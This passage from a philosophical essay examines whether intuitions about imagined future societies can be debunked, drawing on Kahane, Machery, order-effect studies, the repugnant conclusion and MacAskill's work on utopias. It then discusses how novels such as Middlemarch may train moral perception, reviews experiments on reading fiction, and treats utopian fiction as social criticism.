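The first premise is harder to establish than it looks, because every belief has some irrelevant causes. If Einstein had been a better musician, he might never have taken up physics, but that is no reason to doubt relativity. The premise requires an irrelevant cause that explains the belief so fully that good reasons played no part. Kahane discusses a suggestion that Karl Marx's views on alienation came from a painful skin disease. Even if the disease gave Marx the idea, he could have later found good arguments for it. Intuitions are more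 vulnerable to this kind of challenge, because people often have no further argument for them.

If readers dislike an imagined world partly because it is strange, their dislike is weaker evidence that the world is bad, but it is still some evidence. Suppose, using invented figures, that 90% of readers would dislike a bad world and 30% would dislike a good one. If the world was equally likely to be good or bad at the outset, a reader's dislike makes it 75% likely to be bad. Now suppose that strangeness puts off half of the readers who would otherwise have liked each world. Then 95% dislike the bad world and 65% dislike the good one, so a reader's dislike makes the world only about 59% likely to be bad.

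The second premise assumes that there is a truth for the intuition to track, an assumption Kahane thinks people often overlook. If value depends on what we ultimately care about, there is no independent standard that our deepest concerns could fail to match, so their evolutionary origin doesn't discredit them. But even on this view, people can be wrong about what life in a future society would be like. A debunking argument that appeals to a factual error therefore works whichever view of value is right.

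A successful debunking argument doesn't show that a belief is false, and both sides of a dispute can be vulnerable to one. Kahane cites Tim Mulgan's point that many undergraduates find the experience machine unconvincing as an objection to hedonism, and that few of them go on to become philosophers. Philosophers' agreement that the objection is convincing may therefore be partly a selection effect. But hedonists rely on the belief that pleasure is good, which Kahane considers one of the most obvious targets for an evolutionary debunking argument.

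### Far-fetched cases

In *Real People* (1988), the philosopher Kathleen Wilkes objected to far-fetched thought experiments because they leave the background unspecified. In one, we consider what we would say if people split in two like amoebas. Wilkes wanted to know how often they split, whether they can predict it, and what becomes of marriage and universities. Until someone answers these questions, we don't know what world we are judging. Galileo's thought experiment about falling stones doesn't have this problem, because hardly anything about the rest of the world affects the argument.

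A novel supplies more background than a philosopher's thought experiment, but never enough to describe a whole society. Someone who dislikes a future in which nobody ages has probably assumed something about who gets the good jobs, and might judge that future differently under another assumption. Sometimes, though, no plausible background would change the judgment, as when a society tortures children for fun.

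Edouard Machery's *Philosophy Within Its Proper Bounds* (2017) attacks the use of imagined cases more broadly. Philosophers use these cases to choose between theories that agree about everyday life, so the cases have to be unusual. They also split properties that normally go together, and their vivid details are hard to separate from the point at issue. Machery thinks these features make our judgements unreliable, so that they can change with the order of the cases or the background of the person judging. He concludes that philosophers should suspend judgement about a case unless they know that it produces reliable judgements.

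Herman Cappelen replies in *Experimental Philosophy Without Intuitions* that unusual cases can be very easy to judge. Nobody has met an orange elephant, but we would have no trouble recognising one. He seems right that strangeness alone isn't the problem. It is more worrying when an imagined future separates properties that usually occur together. Most happy people we know also have friends, projects and some freedom, so we get little practice at judging happiness without those things.

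Machery also has to generalise from the cases that researchers have tested to all the others. He argues that the tested ones are famous and that philosophers copy them when they invent new ones. *Are Gettier cases disturbing?* challenges this step by arguing that Gettier's cases needn't have the features that worry Machery.

The Brains Blog's *The Reliability of Case Judgments* suggests that if people's verdicts on a case never settle, there may be no fact of the matter about it. If so, careful readers who can't agree whether a strange society is good may not be mistaken, because the question may have no definite answer.

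### Order effects among philosophers

In *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested whether expertise protects people from irrelevant influences. They gave versions of the trolley problem to 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 academics from other fields. Among participants who judged the switch case before the case of pushing someone, 24% rated the two actions as morally equal, compared with 45% of those who judged the push first.

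The order affected philosophers about as much as it did other academics. Among professors who specialised in ethics, 26% rated the two actions as equal when the switch case came first and 56% when it came second, though only 99 of them took part in this comparison. Schwitzgebel and Cushman also told half the participants to think carefully and consider other ways of describing each case. These participants took about twice as long to answer, but the order affected them just as much.

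Wording had an even larger effect. In a version of Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem, 79% of philosophers chose the risky programme when the options described how many people would die, and 32% when they described how many would be saved. The figures for other academics were 83% and 43%.

The order of the cases affected some judgements much more than others. On a seven-point scale of moral badness, the average rating for flipping the switch rose from 3.2 to 4.2 when that case came second, while the rating for pushing changed by only 0.3. Order effects are therefore a better reason to distrust lukewarm verdicts than firm ones. Schwitzgebel and Cushman also failed to replicate their earlier finding that the order of the cases changed which general principle philosophers endorsed afterwards.

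Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* says that later studies have confirmed the order effects. Nobody seems to have tested whether order also affects judgments of whole societies, but someone who reads *Brave New World* before *Island* might well judge Pala differently from someone who reads *Island* first.

Many findings about intuitions are sturdier than this suggests. Cova, Strickland and colleagues, in *Estimating the Reproducibility of Experimental Philosophy*, organised 20 research teams to repeat 40 studies. Depending on the measure of success, between 71% and 78% of the results held up, compared with 36% to 47% in a similar project in psychology. The rate depended heavily on what the study had varied:

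| What the study varied | Number of studies | Successfully repeated |
|---|---|---|
| The content of the case | 31 | 90% |
| The way researchers presented it | 4 | 25% |
| The people who judged it | 4 | 25% |

This is a problem for Machery, who relies on the effects of presentation and of differences between people. But each of those groups contained only four studies, and one of the failed replications was of a study that had originally found no difference between people. In *Philosophical Intuitions Are Surprisingly Stable Across Both Demographic Groups and Situations*, Knobe draws the optimistic conclusion stated in his title. Stich and Machery (2023), in *Demographic Differences in Philosophical Intuition*, reply that his picture of the research is radically misleading. Even if Knobe is right, intuitions that people share can still be consistently wrong.

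### Numbers too large to picture

Judgements about the distant future often involve billions or trillions of people. The philosopher Derek Parfit described a much-discussed example, the *repugnant conclusion*. It holds that for any population of very happy people, some much larger population whose lives are barely worth living would be better. For example, suppose we measure a population's value by adding up its well-being:

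- 10 billion people at 100 each: 1 trillion
- 10 trillion people at 1 each: 10 trillion

The second population scores ten times as much, but most people find it clearly worse.

John Broome argues in *Weighing Lives* (2004) that we shouldn't trust this reaction, because even the best philosophers can't intuitively grasp tens of billions of people. Michael Huemer makes a similar argument in *In Defence of Repugnance* (2008), adding that we're bad at seeing how very small amounts of value add up. When we compare the two populations, we notice that life is a hundred times worse in the larger one but barely register that it has a thousand times as many people.

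We can test this explanation by shrinking the numbers. Suppose the choice is between 10 people at 100 each and 10,000 people at 1 each. The totals still differ by a factor of ten, but 10,000 people would fit in a small stadium. Anyone who still prefers the ten happy people probably objects to losing the best things in life, and the difficulty of picturing trillions doesn't discredit that objection.

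### A certain utopia or a gamble

The philosophers Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill apply similar doubts to good futures in Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025). They describe a "common-sense utopia" with a hundred billion people at any one time, all wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. War has ended, nature has recovered, and animals suffer very little.

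Suppose we could choose between a guaranteed common-sense utopia and a gamble with a 10% chance of the best possible future and a 90% chance of extinction within a few hundred years. Most people would probably choose the utopia. Moorhouse and MacAskill share that intuition but think it is mistaken. If extinction is worth 0 and the best future is worth 1, the gamble is better only if the utopia is worth less than 0.1. They are asking which prospect we should *hope* for, and they accept that it could be wrong to take such a risk with other people's lives.

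They argue that a happy society could still get something very important wrong, and its citizens might never notice. It might mistreat huge numbers of digital minds, stay far smaller than it should, or act on the wrong theory of well-being. Today's main theories of well-being have mostly the same implications for how to help people, but very different ones for what future a civilisation should choose if it could design new kinds of minds.

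To show how one flaw could ruin an otherwise excellent future, Moorhouse and MacAskill score it from 0 to 1 on several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, and multiply the scores. They give an example with six factors:

0.94 × 0.98 × 0.03 × 0.89 × 0.99 × 0.87 ≈ 0.021

The factors' average score is 0.78, but the future achieves only about 2% of the possible value, because the scores are multiplied together and one of them is 0.03. Another example has five independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The best 0.1% of futures then score about 0.48 or more, while a future that beats three-quarters of the others may score only 0.034, about 7% of that.

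They also offer a debunking explanation of why a great future seems within reach. When we can nearly attain a goal, our minds make it seem as if it would give us most of what we need, but once we reach it, we want more. We may be making the same mistake about utopia.

These results depend heavily on the assumptions. If a rich, free society reliably scored 0.9 on each of five factors, the product would be 0.59, which Moorhouse and MacAskill would call "mostly great". Averaging the six scores instead of multiplying them would raise the value from 2% to 78%. They defend multiplying by arguing that a future of happy, free clones could fall far short of the ideal, but that is itself an intuition about a very unfamiliar world. They also compare such a future to a person whose life is going well except for chronic pain. That person could be much better off, but few people would say their life has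 only 2% of the value of the best lives.

Some futures could also be worse than extinction, for example if people spread suffering animals to other planets. The model leaves these out because no factor can fall below zero. Simply allowing negative scores wouldn't work, because two disasters would multiply into something good:

−0.5 × −0.5 = 0.25

We would need to weigh at least some harms separately. This could also make a gamble on a radically different future less attractive, since the result might be worse than nothing.

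Moorhouse and MacAskill also argue from scale. If value grows in proportion to resources, a civilisation confined to our galaxy would achieve only about one 20-billionth of the value it could achieve across all the galaxies within reach. But on this view, even a 0.001% chance of a near-best future would be better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia, a conclusion they admit can seem fanatical.

We could avoid this by limiting the total value of good things, but that creates another problem. Suppose a common-sense utopia around one star gets us halfway to the limit, and bad things have a separate limit that works the same way. If a civilisation filled 10²² stars with wonderful lives, except for one star full of misery, it would lose about half its value. They find that the view is more forgiving if we subtract the bad from the good before applying the limit, but think this version has serious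 problems too.

In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) worries that abstract arguments like these could lead people astray, and says he isn't arguing that we should abandon common sense. His caution seems justified. A pleasant future could quite plausibly fall well short of the best one, but it's much less clear that anyone who prefers the certain utopia is making a mistake, because the arguments against that preference rest on assumptions at least as uncertain as the intuition behind it.

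### Past moral errors

Some doubts about our moral intuitions don't depend on any theory of value. In *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* (2015), Evan Williams argues that our own society is probably doing something terribly wrong without realising it. Most past societies did, including those that practised slavery, and their members were often as confident as we are. There are also many separate ways to go wrong. If a society faces 15 independent moral questions and has a 95% chance of getting each one right, it has a 54% chance of making at least one mistake.

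Moorhouse and MacAskill add that nearly every moral outlook condemns some huge feature of today's world. Tens of billions of farmed animals live in misery every year, while opponents of abortion point to more than 70 million abortions a year. These outlooks can't all be right, but it would be surprising if they were all wrong. Moorhouse and MacAskill use "moral catastrophe" to mean a great loss of value, whereas Williams uses it to mean serious wrongdoing.

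We should therefore be less confident in our judgment when a future society's values shock us, since our own may be wrong. But history also gives us reason to distrust people who are sure they have found better ones. Many early twentieth-century reformers considered compulsory sterilisation a mark of progress, and the people who were horrified by it were right.

Williams's argument can't justify distrusting all our moral judgements. It draws lessons from past errors such as slavery, and we have to rely on some of our moral judgements to recognise these as errors.

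### Kass on repugnance

Leon Kass thinks some revulsion deserves much more respect. In *The Wisdom of Repugnance* (1997), an essay against human cloning, he calls repugnance "the emotional expression of deep wisdom" that reason can't fully put into words. He asks whether anyone can fully justify the horror of incest between father and daughter, or of eating human flesh. In his view, these acts don't become acceptable just because the arguments against them seem weaker than the horror.

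Kass admits that revulsion isn't an argument and that people now calmly accept some things that once disgusted them. Interracial marriage is an example, and the people it disgusted probably thought their disgust was wisdom too. Revulsion therefore needs further support before we can rely on it.

Kass's defence of repugnance is weakest when applied to unfamiliar worlds, where people have no experience to support the feeling. Families and communities have seen what incest does to people, and horror at it might sum up more of that knowledge than anyone can explain. But nobody had seen a cloned child grow up when Kass wrote, and nobody has lived in a society without ageing.

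A new practice can still resemble an old one. Kass argues that cloning would turn having children into a kind of manufacturing, and we know something about parents who treat their children as products. So we can ask whether the parents of a cloned child would behave that way. Even if they wouldn't, Kass's repugnance was useful because it led us to a question we can investigate.

### Where debunking stops

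People can easily end up using debunking arguments only against intuitions they dislike. Someone who wants radical change can accuse their critics of status quo bias without asking where their own enthusiasm comes from.

Kahane finds a similar problem in arguments by Joshua Greene and Peter Singer. Greene suggests that we object more to pushing someone in front of a trolley than to diverting it with a switch because our ancestors evolved a strong reaction to close-up violence but never encountered switches. Singer thinks such explanations count against relying on moral intuitions and in favour of utilitarianism, which asks us to promote everyone's well-being equally. But evolution also helps explain why we care about other people at all. Kahane compares this to a man who feels driven to count the blades of grass in his own garden. Telling him that his garden is nothing special doesn't give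 him a reason to count all the grass in the world.

If evolutionary influence is enough to discredit a value, we may have very few values left. Sharon Street and Richard Joyce have made sweeping arguments of this kind but draw different conclusions from them. Kahane doubts that anyone can use debunking arguments against a few chosen moral beliefs without undermining many others, including the belief that pain is bad. Without any such beliefs, we would have no starting point for judging possible futures.

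Strohminger, in a review also titled *Philosophy Within Its Proper Bounds*, makes a similar complaint about Machery. His arguments seem to rely on judgements about actual cases, such as what the surveys show, and he defines the method he attacks so broadly that it may include those judgements. She says that if he narrows the definition, his proposed reforms become much less radical.

One possible reply is that the arguments needn't apply equally to all moral beliefs. These beliefs differ a great deal between cultures, so evolution can't easily explain them all. Kahane considers reducing our confidence in a belief only in proportion to evolution's influence on it, but that influence would be very difficult to measure.

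### Conditions for discounting an intuition

Debunking arguments are safest when they rely on errors we can check. Researchers didn't have to decide what makes a life good to show that healthy people's forecasts about dialysis were far too gloomy, so the result doesn't cast doubt on all our values at once.

Suppose someone reads about people who live for a thousand years and feels that such a life would be unbearably dull. We should discount this feeling if we have evidence that something irrelevant produced it. A plausible story about evolution or upbringing isn't enough. We could look for such evidence by giving other readers a version that describes many ordinary days, or one that introduces the longer lives a decade at a time. If those readers don't find the life dull, the original reaction probably came from how the first reader pictured the society.

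For us to discount an intuition, the irrelevant cause also has to affect good worlds nearly as much as bad ones. If readers find long lives equally dull whether the characters have interesting work or nothing to do, we learn very little from their reaction. If the dullness disappears only when the characters have something worthwhile to do, readers are noticing something important.

Attraction to the thousand-year life has to pass the same tests as aversion to it. People who find it attractive may be thinking about escaping death next year and hardly at all about what they would do in their ninth century of life. If both reactions fail, we should become less certain whether the society is good, without moving towards either side.

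Discounting an intuition, even heavily, doesn't weaken a reader's other reasons for objecting to an imagined world. Someone who worries that a dictator could stay in power for 900 years may also find long lives creepy, but explaining away the creepiness doesn't address the worry about the dictator.

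## What literature can teach about value

People can misjudge a way of life by reacting to something irrelevant, such as its strangeness, or by failing to notice something important. Several philosophers think novels help with the second problem in ways that arguments and principles can't.

### Looking again

In *The Idea of Perfection*, published in The Yale Review, the novelist and philosopher Iris Murdoch describes a mother, M, who thinks her son has married beneath him. M finds her daughter-in-law, D, good-hearted but rude, undignified and "tirelessly juvenile". She behaves beautifully towards D, so nobody knows what she really thinks. But M admits to herself that she may be snobbish and is certainly jealous, and she decides to look again. Gradually she comes to see D as spontaneous rather than undignified, and youthful rather than juvenile. Murdoch adds that D may have emigrated or died,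 so only M's mind can have changed.

Murdoch thinks that M has done something morally good, even though nobody could have observed it. She was arguing against philosophers who treated morality as a matter of choices and public actions. She compares the person they describe to a customer who looks over the goods in a shop and picks some. Murdoch thinks the way we see people matters before we choose anything. She calls M's effort *attention*, a term she borrows from Simone Weil, and describes it as "a just and loving gaze directed upon an individual reality".

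M makes progress by finding better words. Words like "vulgar" and "spontaneous" describe a person and also evaluate them, and philosophers call the ideas they express *thick concepts*. Murdoch thinks knowing the language isn't enough to understand these concepts fully. Our idea of courage at forty, for example, differs from the one we had at twenty. She considers the study of literature the most essential part of culture because it teaches people how to picture and understand human situations.

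M might be fooling herself into a kinder view because she doesn't want to believe that her son made a mistake. Murdoch accepts that in real life this could be very hard to tell, and she warns that a clever set of concepts can also corrupt people.

### What principles leave out

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum makes a similar case for particular novels. In *Love's Knowledge* (1990), she gives a kind of priority to perceiving particular people and situations over applying abstract rules. You may firmly believe you should be kind to your father and still not notice that your help humiliates him.

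Nussbaum's favourite example is Henry James's *The Golden Bowl*. Maggie Verver discovers that her husband is having an affair with her father's wife, and she and her father, Adam, have to separate without hurting each other. They do much of this by watching each other. *Literature and Ethical Theory* quotes a moment when Maggie sees her father overcome by "the shame, the pity, the better knowledge". In another scene, Adam pictures his daughter as a sea creature, and so comes to see her as a woman with a life of her own. "He respected her independence" would be an accurate summary, but Nussbaum thinks it would leave out how he sees her, which is part of what he does well.

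In *Poetic Justice* (1995), Martha Nussbaum argues that judges and policymakers need literary imagination too. One of her main examples is Charles Dickens's *Hard Times*, in which a teacher tells Sissy Jupe about a town of a million people where only 25 starve to death in the streets each year, and asks what she thinks of that proportion. Sissy answers that it must be just as hard on the ones who starved, however many others there were. The teacher tells her she is wrong. The figure of 0.0025% is useful for comparing towns, but, as Sissy noticed, it leaves out how hard starving is on each person.

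Nussbaum thinks philosophy can help readers draw out what a novel has to offer (Kalášková, 2024, *The Power of Literature*). She doesn't want novels to replace moral philosophy.

### Changing someone's mind without an argument

Cora Diamond goes further in her essay "Anything but Argument?", a reply to the philosopher Onora O'Neill's review of a book by Stephen Clark on the moral status of animals. According to Kalášková, O'Neill complained that Clark appealed to readers' hearts and offered a vision without arguments, so he couldn't rationally convince anyone who disagreed. Diamond replies that arguments don't convince everyone either, and that people don't come to all their beliefs by evaluating principles. Stories can lead people to see animals, or each other, differently, and she thinks this can be a legitimate way to convince them.

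For example, suppose you think a colleague's remark was an insult, and a friend suggests that it was a clumsy apology. You remember that your colleague looked nervous and had brought you coffee. You now have a good reason to change your mind, because the new interpretation makes better sense of what happened, even though your friend hasn't given you premises and a conclusion.

Propaganda also changes how people see things. A film that makes viewers see refugees as an infestation may be just as vivid as one that makes them see refugees as neighbours. So a new way of seeing needs further support, such as facts that the old one couldn't explain. Kalášková accepts that both reason and feeling can go wrong, and points out that a valid argument can have a false conclusion.

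### Fiction as a laboratory

The philosopher Catherine Elgin compares fiction to science. She says that something *exemplifies* a feature if it both has the feature and refers to it. In the Michelson–Morley experiment, physicists measured how long light took to travel equal distances in different directions, which drew attention to the fact that its speed doesn't vary. Jackson Pollock's painting *Number One* draws attention to the thickness of paint through its clots and dribbles. All paint has some thickness, but most painters use it without drawing attention to it.

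A novelist can isolate features of human life to study their effects. Jane Austen told her niece that three or four families in a country village were "the very thing to work on". Elgin treats such a small setting as a way of controlling an experiment, since leaving out war and politics makes it easier to follow the effects of pride, money or a misunderstanding.

The obvious weakness of the comparison is that Austen could decide whom Elizabeth Bennet would marry, but Michelson and Morley couldn't decide how long the light would take. Elgin's idea works better if we think of a novel as a sample. A paint card helps you recognise a colour, but you still have to look at your neighbour's kitchen to find out whether it is that colour. In the same way, Austen can help readers recognise a certain kind of pride, but they have to find out for themselves who has it.

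### A paragraph of *Middlemarch*

Maitzen (2006) agrees with Nussbaum about what fiction can do but thinks Henry James is a poor example because the kind of consciousness he portrays is elitist and "morally inert". She recommends George Eliot's *Middlemarch* instead.

In that novel, Dorothea Brooke, a young idealist, marries Edward Casaubon, a dry scholar more than twice her age, because she hopes to help him with a great book. The marriage is a disappointment. By chapter 29, readers have seen it mostly from Dorothea's side and have heard her neighbours make fun of her husband. One of them jokes that a drop of his blood under a magnifying glass was "all semicolons and parentheses". The chapter begins with Dorothea at home one morning, but Eliot breaks off mid-sentence to ask, "but why always Dorothea?"

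A plot summary could report that Casaubon was unhappy too, but a reader of the summary wouldn't have spent 28 chapters hardly caring whether he was. The interruption works because readers were expecting another scene about Dorothea, and probably looking forward to it. Eliot then protests against giving all our sympathy to "the young skins that look blooming in spite of trouble", suggesting an embarrassing reason for our interest in Dorothea. She may deserve sympathy, but readers have also favoured her because she is young and attractive.

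Eliot next mentions Casaubon's blinking eyes and white moles, which other characters find repellent, and says in the same sentence that he was "spiritually a-hungered like the rest of us". Readers have to look past his appearance to see this hunger, much as they would if they met him.

She doesn't excuse him, though. A few lines later we learn that he wanted a young wife because she would be "more educable and submissive". So readers have to pity him and disapprove of him at the same time. A summary could easily turn him into either a villain or a victim.

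All of this could have happened to Murdoch's M, except that M decides on her own to look again, while Eliot has to prompt her readers to do so. M's task is also harder, because she has no narrator to tell her what D is like, whereas Eliot invented Casaubon and can tell readers what is going on inside him.

### Trivial truths and cultured villains

In a 1992 article, the philosopher Jerome Stolnitz argued that the truths people find in literature are trivial. The lesson of *Pride and Prejudice*, for example, seems to be that pride and prejudice keep attractive people apart, which people can learn without reading a novel. By the same reasoning, the lesson of chapter 29 of *Middlemarch* would be that boring people have feelings.

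One reply is that people often fail to act on what they know. *Learning from Fiction* (Currie, Ferguson and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the film *The Third Man*, whose message is roughly that you shouldn't support your friends when they do evil things. Almost everyone agrees with this, but someone whose friend is in trouble may still need a vivid reminder. The paper also cites the philosopher Noël Carroll, who thinks art mostly teaches us how to apply maxims we already have. Readers of *Middlemarch* already believed that boring people have feelings, but may not have noticed that they were ignoring Casaubon's.

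Reboul takes a middle position in *Narrative Fictions, rival realities and ethics*. She doubts that fiction conveys general ethical truths or extends people's natural empathy, but thinks it can fill out readers' thick concepts and make their judgements less self-righteous. Friend (2023) puts more weight on ordinary facts in *Fiction, Belief and Understanding*, arguing that novels are about the world we live in and that learning facts from them helps to explain their other benefits.

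In "Against Ethical Criticism" (1997), the judge and legal scholar Richard Posner doubted that reading literature makes anyone a better person. He pointed out that many Nazis were highly cultured, that professors of literature don't seem to behave better than other people, and that understanding how others feel also helps people who want to manipulate them. Nussbaum answered that her claims were only about certain novels, read in a certain way. But Posner could reply that she chooses those novels because she already approves of their values. Kalášková notes that Nussbaum always picks works with an attentive character or narrator for readers to imitate, which makes it hard to tell whether readers learn to be attentive or just admire someone who is.

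Some Nazis were well-read, so reading isn't enough to make people good. But their example doesn't show that reading makes no difference, since we can't know how they would have behaved without books.

In *Imagining and Knowing* (2020), the philosopher Gregory Currie asks for evidence that readers learn anything from fiction. He and his colleagues observe in *Learning from Fiction* that defenders of literature mostly describe its effect on themselves. We wouldn't take pupils' word that they had learned French very well, and we have exams to check. The film *Fail Safe* (1964) shows how an accidental nuclear attack on the Soviet Union might happen despite the American safeguards. People who knew the real procedures could check the film against them, and it turned out to be inaccurate. Currie and his colleagues don't see how anyone could do the same for Henry James's *The Golden Bowl*. They suspect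 that James's difficult style makes checking even harder, because it takes up attention that readers might otherwise give to asking whether real people behave like that.

### What experiments on readers have found

The best-known attempt to provide such evidence is a 2013 paper in *Science* by David Kidd and Emanuele Castano. In five experiments, they gave people short passages to read and then tested their understanding of other people's thoughts and feelings. In the main test, participants looked at 36 photographs showing only a person's eyes and chose which of four words best described what each person was thinking or feeling. Those who had read literary fiction generally did better than those who had read popular fiction, nonfiction or nothing.

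Other researchers had trouble repeating this. In 2016 Maria Panero and her colleagues, working in three separate research groups, tested 792 people and found no significant advantage for literary fiction over any of the alternatives. Kidd and Castano blamed flaws in the replication, including that some participants hadn't properly read the passages. In 2018 Colin Camerer and a large team repeated 21 social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*, including Kidd and Castano's. They replicated the findings of 13, but not Kidd and Castano's.

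Pooling many studies gives a slightly more encouraging result. *Fiction reading has a small positive impact on social cognition* (Dodell-Feder and Tamir, 2018) combined 14 experiments and found that reading fiction improved social cognition by an average of 0.15 standard deviations. On a test with a standard deviation of four questions, that would be an improvement of about 0.6 of a question.

*Cognitive Effects and Correlates of Reading Fiction* (Wimmer, Currie and colleagues, 2024) combines the results of 70 experiments on about 11,000 people in total, using methods registered in advance. The table gives the average advantage of people who read fiction, in standard deviations.

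| | Average advantage | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All experiments | 0.14 | 0.06 to 0.21 |
| Compared with reading nothing | 0.23 | 0.14 to 0.32 |
| Compared with reading nonfiction | 0.10 | 0.02 to 0.18 |
| Empathy | 0.16 | 0.07 to 0.24 |
| Understanding mental states | 0.15 | 0.03 to 0.27 |
| Moral thinking | 0.08 | −0.03 to 0.18 |
| Judgements about other groups | 0.14 | −0.07 to 0.35 |
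| Published studies | 0.18 | 0.09 to 0.27 |
| Unpublished studies | 0.04 | −0.11 to 0.18 |

An advantage of 0.14 means that the average fiction reader did better than about 56% of the comparison group. Even this may overstate the benefit, because the effect was close to zero in the unpublished studies, though the difference between published and unpublished studies narrowly missed statistical significance. The effect on moral thinking, which matters most for questions of value, could easily be zero. But it didn't differ significantly from the effect on empathy, so we can't conclude that fiction improves one and not the other.

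Most participants read between 1,500 and 6,000 words, while *Middlemarch* has more than 300,000. Defenders of literature usually have a lifetime of reading in mind, so a small effect from one short passage shouldn't trouble them much. The passage may just briefly activate skills that people already have. Wimmer, Currie and colleagues (2022) assigned 104 people to read a whole book over seven days and found no improvement in social or moral abilities. But with so few people in each of three groups, they would probably have missed an effect as small as 0.14.

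The 2024 paper also pools 114 studies of people's lifetime reading, with 30,503 participants. People who had read more fiction scored slightly higher on empathy (a correlation of 0.11) and on understanding mental states (0.09). The correlation with verbal ability was much higher, at 0.43. This suggests that people who are good with words read more novels, and it is hard to know whether the reading increased their empathy. *Testing correlates of lifetime exposure to print fiction following a multi-method approach* (Wimmer, Currie and Friend, 2021) found no sign that students who read more fiction had better social or moral abilities, but a study of 150 students would usually miss a correlation of 0.11.

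Fiction could also do harm. Wimmer and colleagues mention experiments in which stories reduced prejudice against Arab Muslims and other groups, but they also cite Kris Goffin and Stacie Friend, who argue that fiction may be more likely to increase such biases. Only about a fifth of the results in the pooled experiments concerned anything undesirable, so the experiments are weak evidence that reading is harmless.

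None of these tests measures exactly what Murdoch described. M might have scored well on the photographs of eyes. She may have known exactly what D was feeling and still looked down on her. The tests of moral thinking include questionnaires about how important morality is to people, and M would presumably have called it very important both before and after she changed her mind.

A better test might have some people read chapter 29 of *Middlemarch* and others a summary of it, then give everyone a real dispute in which one side is unattractive and dull. Researchers would count how many facts in the dull person's favour each group noticed. Finding no difference would count against the idea that readers take this kind of attention away with them. Until someone runs such experiments, the claim that novels improve people's moral perception rests mostly on the experience of individual readers. Nussbaum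 needs the evidence more than Murdoch does, because Nussbaum recommends novels to judges as practical training.

### Societies and minds unlike ours

George Eliot had seen unhappy marriages, and readers of *Middlemarch* can compare Casaubon with people they know. An author can imagine the marriages of people who live for a thousand years in as much detail, but nobody has seen such a marriage, so neither the author nor the reader can find out which details are wrong.

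Murdoch's own account suggests that this is a serious problem. She says that we can understand other people only if we share their circumstances to some extent, and that often we can't. M could get help from somebody who knew D. But if a reader thinks the citizens of an imagined future are lonely, there is nobody who knows them and could explain that "lonely" is the wrong word. Currie and colleagues likewise limit their discussion to broadly realistic fiction.

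Fisher's *In defence of fictional examples* discusses how judgements about unrealistic cases can fail to carry over to realistic ones. People who imagine a case like Jack Bauer's, in which torture saves a city, conclude that torture is sometimes permissible. They change their minds when they consider realistic cases, in which torture probably doesn't work. Similarly, a reader's judgement of a contented future in fiction could change if its author had got an important detail wrong.

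Minds very different from ours are even harder to judge. In J. M. Coetzee's *The Lives of Animals* (1999), a fictional novelist called Elizabeth Costello has written a novel about Marion Bloom, a character from James Joyce's *Ulysses*. She argues that if she can think her way into someone who never existed, she can think her way into a bat. The argument isn't convincing, because there is no real Marion Bloom for her to be wrong about, whereas a bat may have experiences that she gets completely wrong. In *The Difficulty of Reality and the Difficulty of Philosophy*, Diamond (2003) reads the book less as a set of arguments about animals than as a portrait of a woman wounded by what people do to them. Such a portrait can teach us a good deal about Costello, but not what it is like to be a bat. Likewise, a novel about a digital mind would not teach us what it is like to be one.

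Readers can carry the habit of looking again from one story to another more easily than any particular judgement. A reader who remembers George Eliot's question in *Middlemarch*, "but why always Dorothea?", could ask of *Brave New World*, "Why always the Savage?" Huxley shows the last days of the Savage's mother, Linda, largely through her son's horror at seeing her drugged and smiling in a hospital bed, and tells us much less about what those days were like for her. Asking the question shows that some of the revulsion comes from seeing Linda from the Savage's point of view. It doesn't show that she was happy, and a reader who invents a happy inner life for her is only adding more fiction.

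Novels can also help readers ask better questions about a real proposal. Suppose planners promise a city in which 99% of residents report that they have enough company. Sissy Jupe from *Hard Times* would ask about the other 1%. Someone who has read about many kinds of loneliness might also ask whether anybody would notice if a resident stopped coming to dinner, or whether people can admit to their friends that they have failed at something.

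Murdoch, Nussbaum and Diamond wrote about how to see people and animals who already exist. If they are right, a list of a future society's achievements could leave out things that matter, and a good novelist might help us notice what it omits. But their arguments give us no reason to trust a novelist's account of how a future society would turn out, or to assume that what is good for Dorothea would be good for someone with very different needs.

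## Utopian fiction as social criticism

A utopia can be useful even to readers who don't trust it as an account of the future. The islanders in Thomas More's *Utopia* make chamber pots and slaves' chains out of gold, so when foreign ambassadors arrive wearing gold chains, the islanders take them for slaves and bow to their servants. More was making fun of how Europeans of his time used gold. Many scholars of utopian literature think this kind of criticism is the genre's main purpose, and that reading utopias as forecasts or blueprints is a mistake.

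### Making the familiar look strange

In *Defining the Literary Genre of Utopia*, the critic Darko Suvin (1973) requires only that a utopia work on "a more perfect principle" than the author's own community, and rejects definitions that require it to be perfect. He also insists that a utopia is first a piece of writing, so we should find out how it works on readers before judging its politics.

According to Suvin, utopian fiction works by *estrangement*, an idea he took from the playwright Bertolt Brecht. Estrangement makes something familiar look strange while keeping it recognisable. The gold in More's *Utopia* is ordinary gold, but after reading about the ambassadors you may notice that its prestige depends on people agreeing to admire it.

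Strangeness often puts readers off an imagined society, but Suvin is interested in what happens when they find their own society strange too. Finding a practice strange isn't an objection to it, since almost any practice looks odd if you describe it as an outsider would. Surgery, for example, could be described as paying strangers to cut you open while you sleep. Estrangement can make readers ask why their society does something, but there may be an excellent reason for it.

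### A boat trip in *News from Nowhere*

In William Morris's *News from Nowhere* (1890), a man falls asleep in Victorian London and wakes up in the twenty-second century. The sociologist Ruth Levitas, in *Marxism, Romanticism and Utopia*, describes what he finds. Fields and gardens have replaced most of the city, nobody buys or sells anything, people enjoy their work, and the Houses of Parliament are now used to store manure.

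On his first morning, the narrator swims in the Thames and then asks the young man who took him out in a boat how much he owes. The boatman thinks he is asking about the tide. Eventually the boatman remembers hearing of the custom of paying, which he finds "troublesome and roundabout". He explains that taking people out on the water is his business and he would do it for anybody. If they all gave him something, he wouldn't know where to put "so many mementos of friendship".

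Most readers would also have offered to pay. The boatman's confusion helps them distinguish doing someone a service from being owed for it, and they can then think of real services that people provide without pay. Volunteers crew most British lifeboats, and many people give blood for free. Unlike the invented boatman, these cases are evidence that payment is optional, at least for some services.

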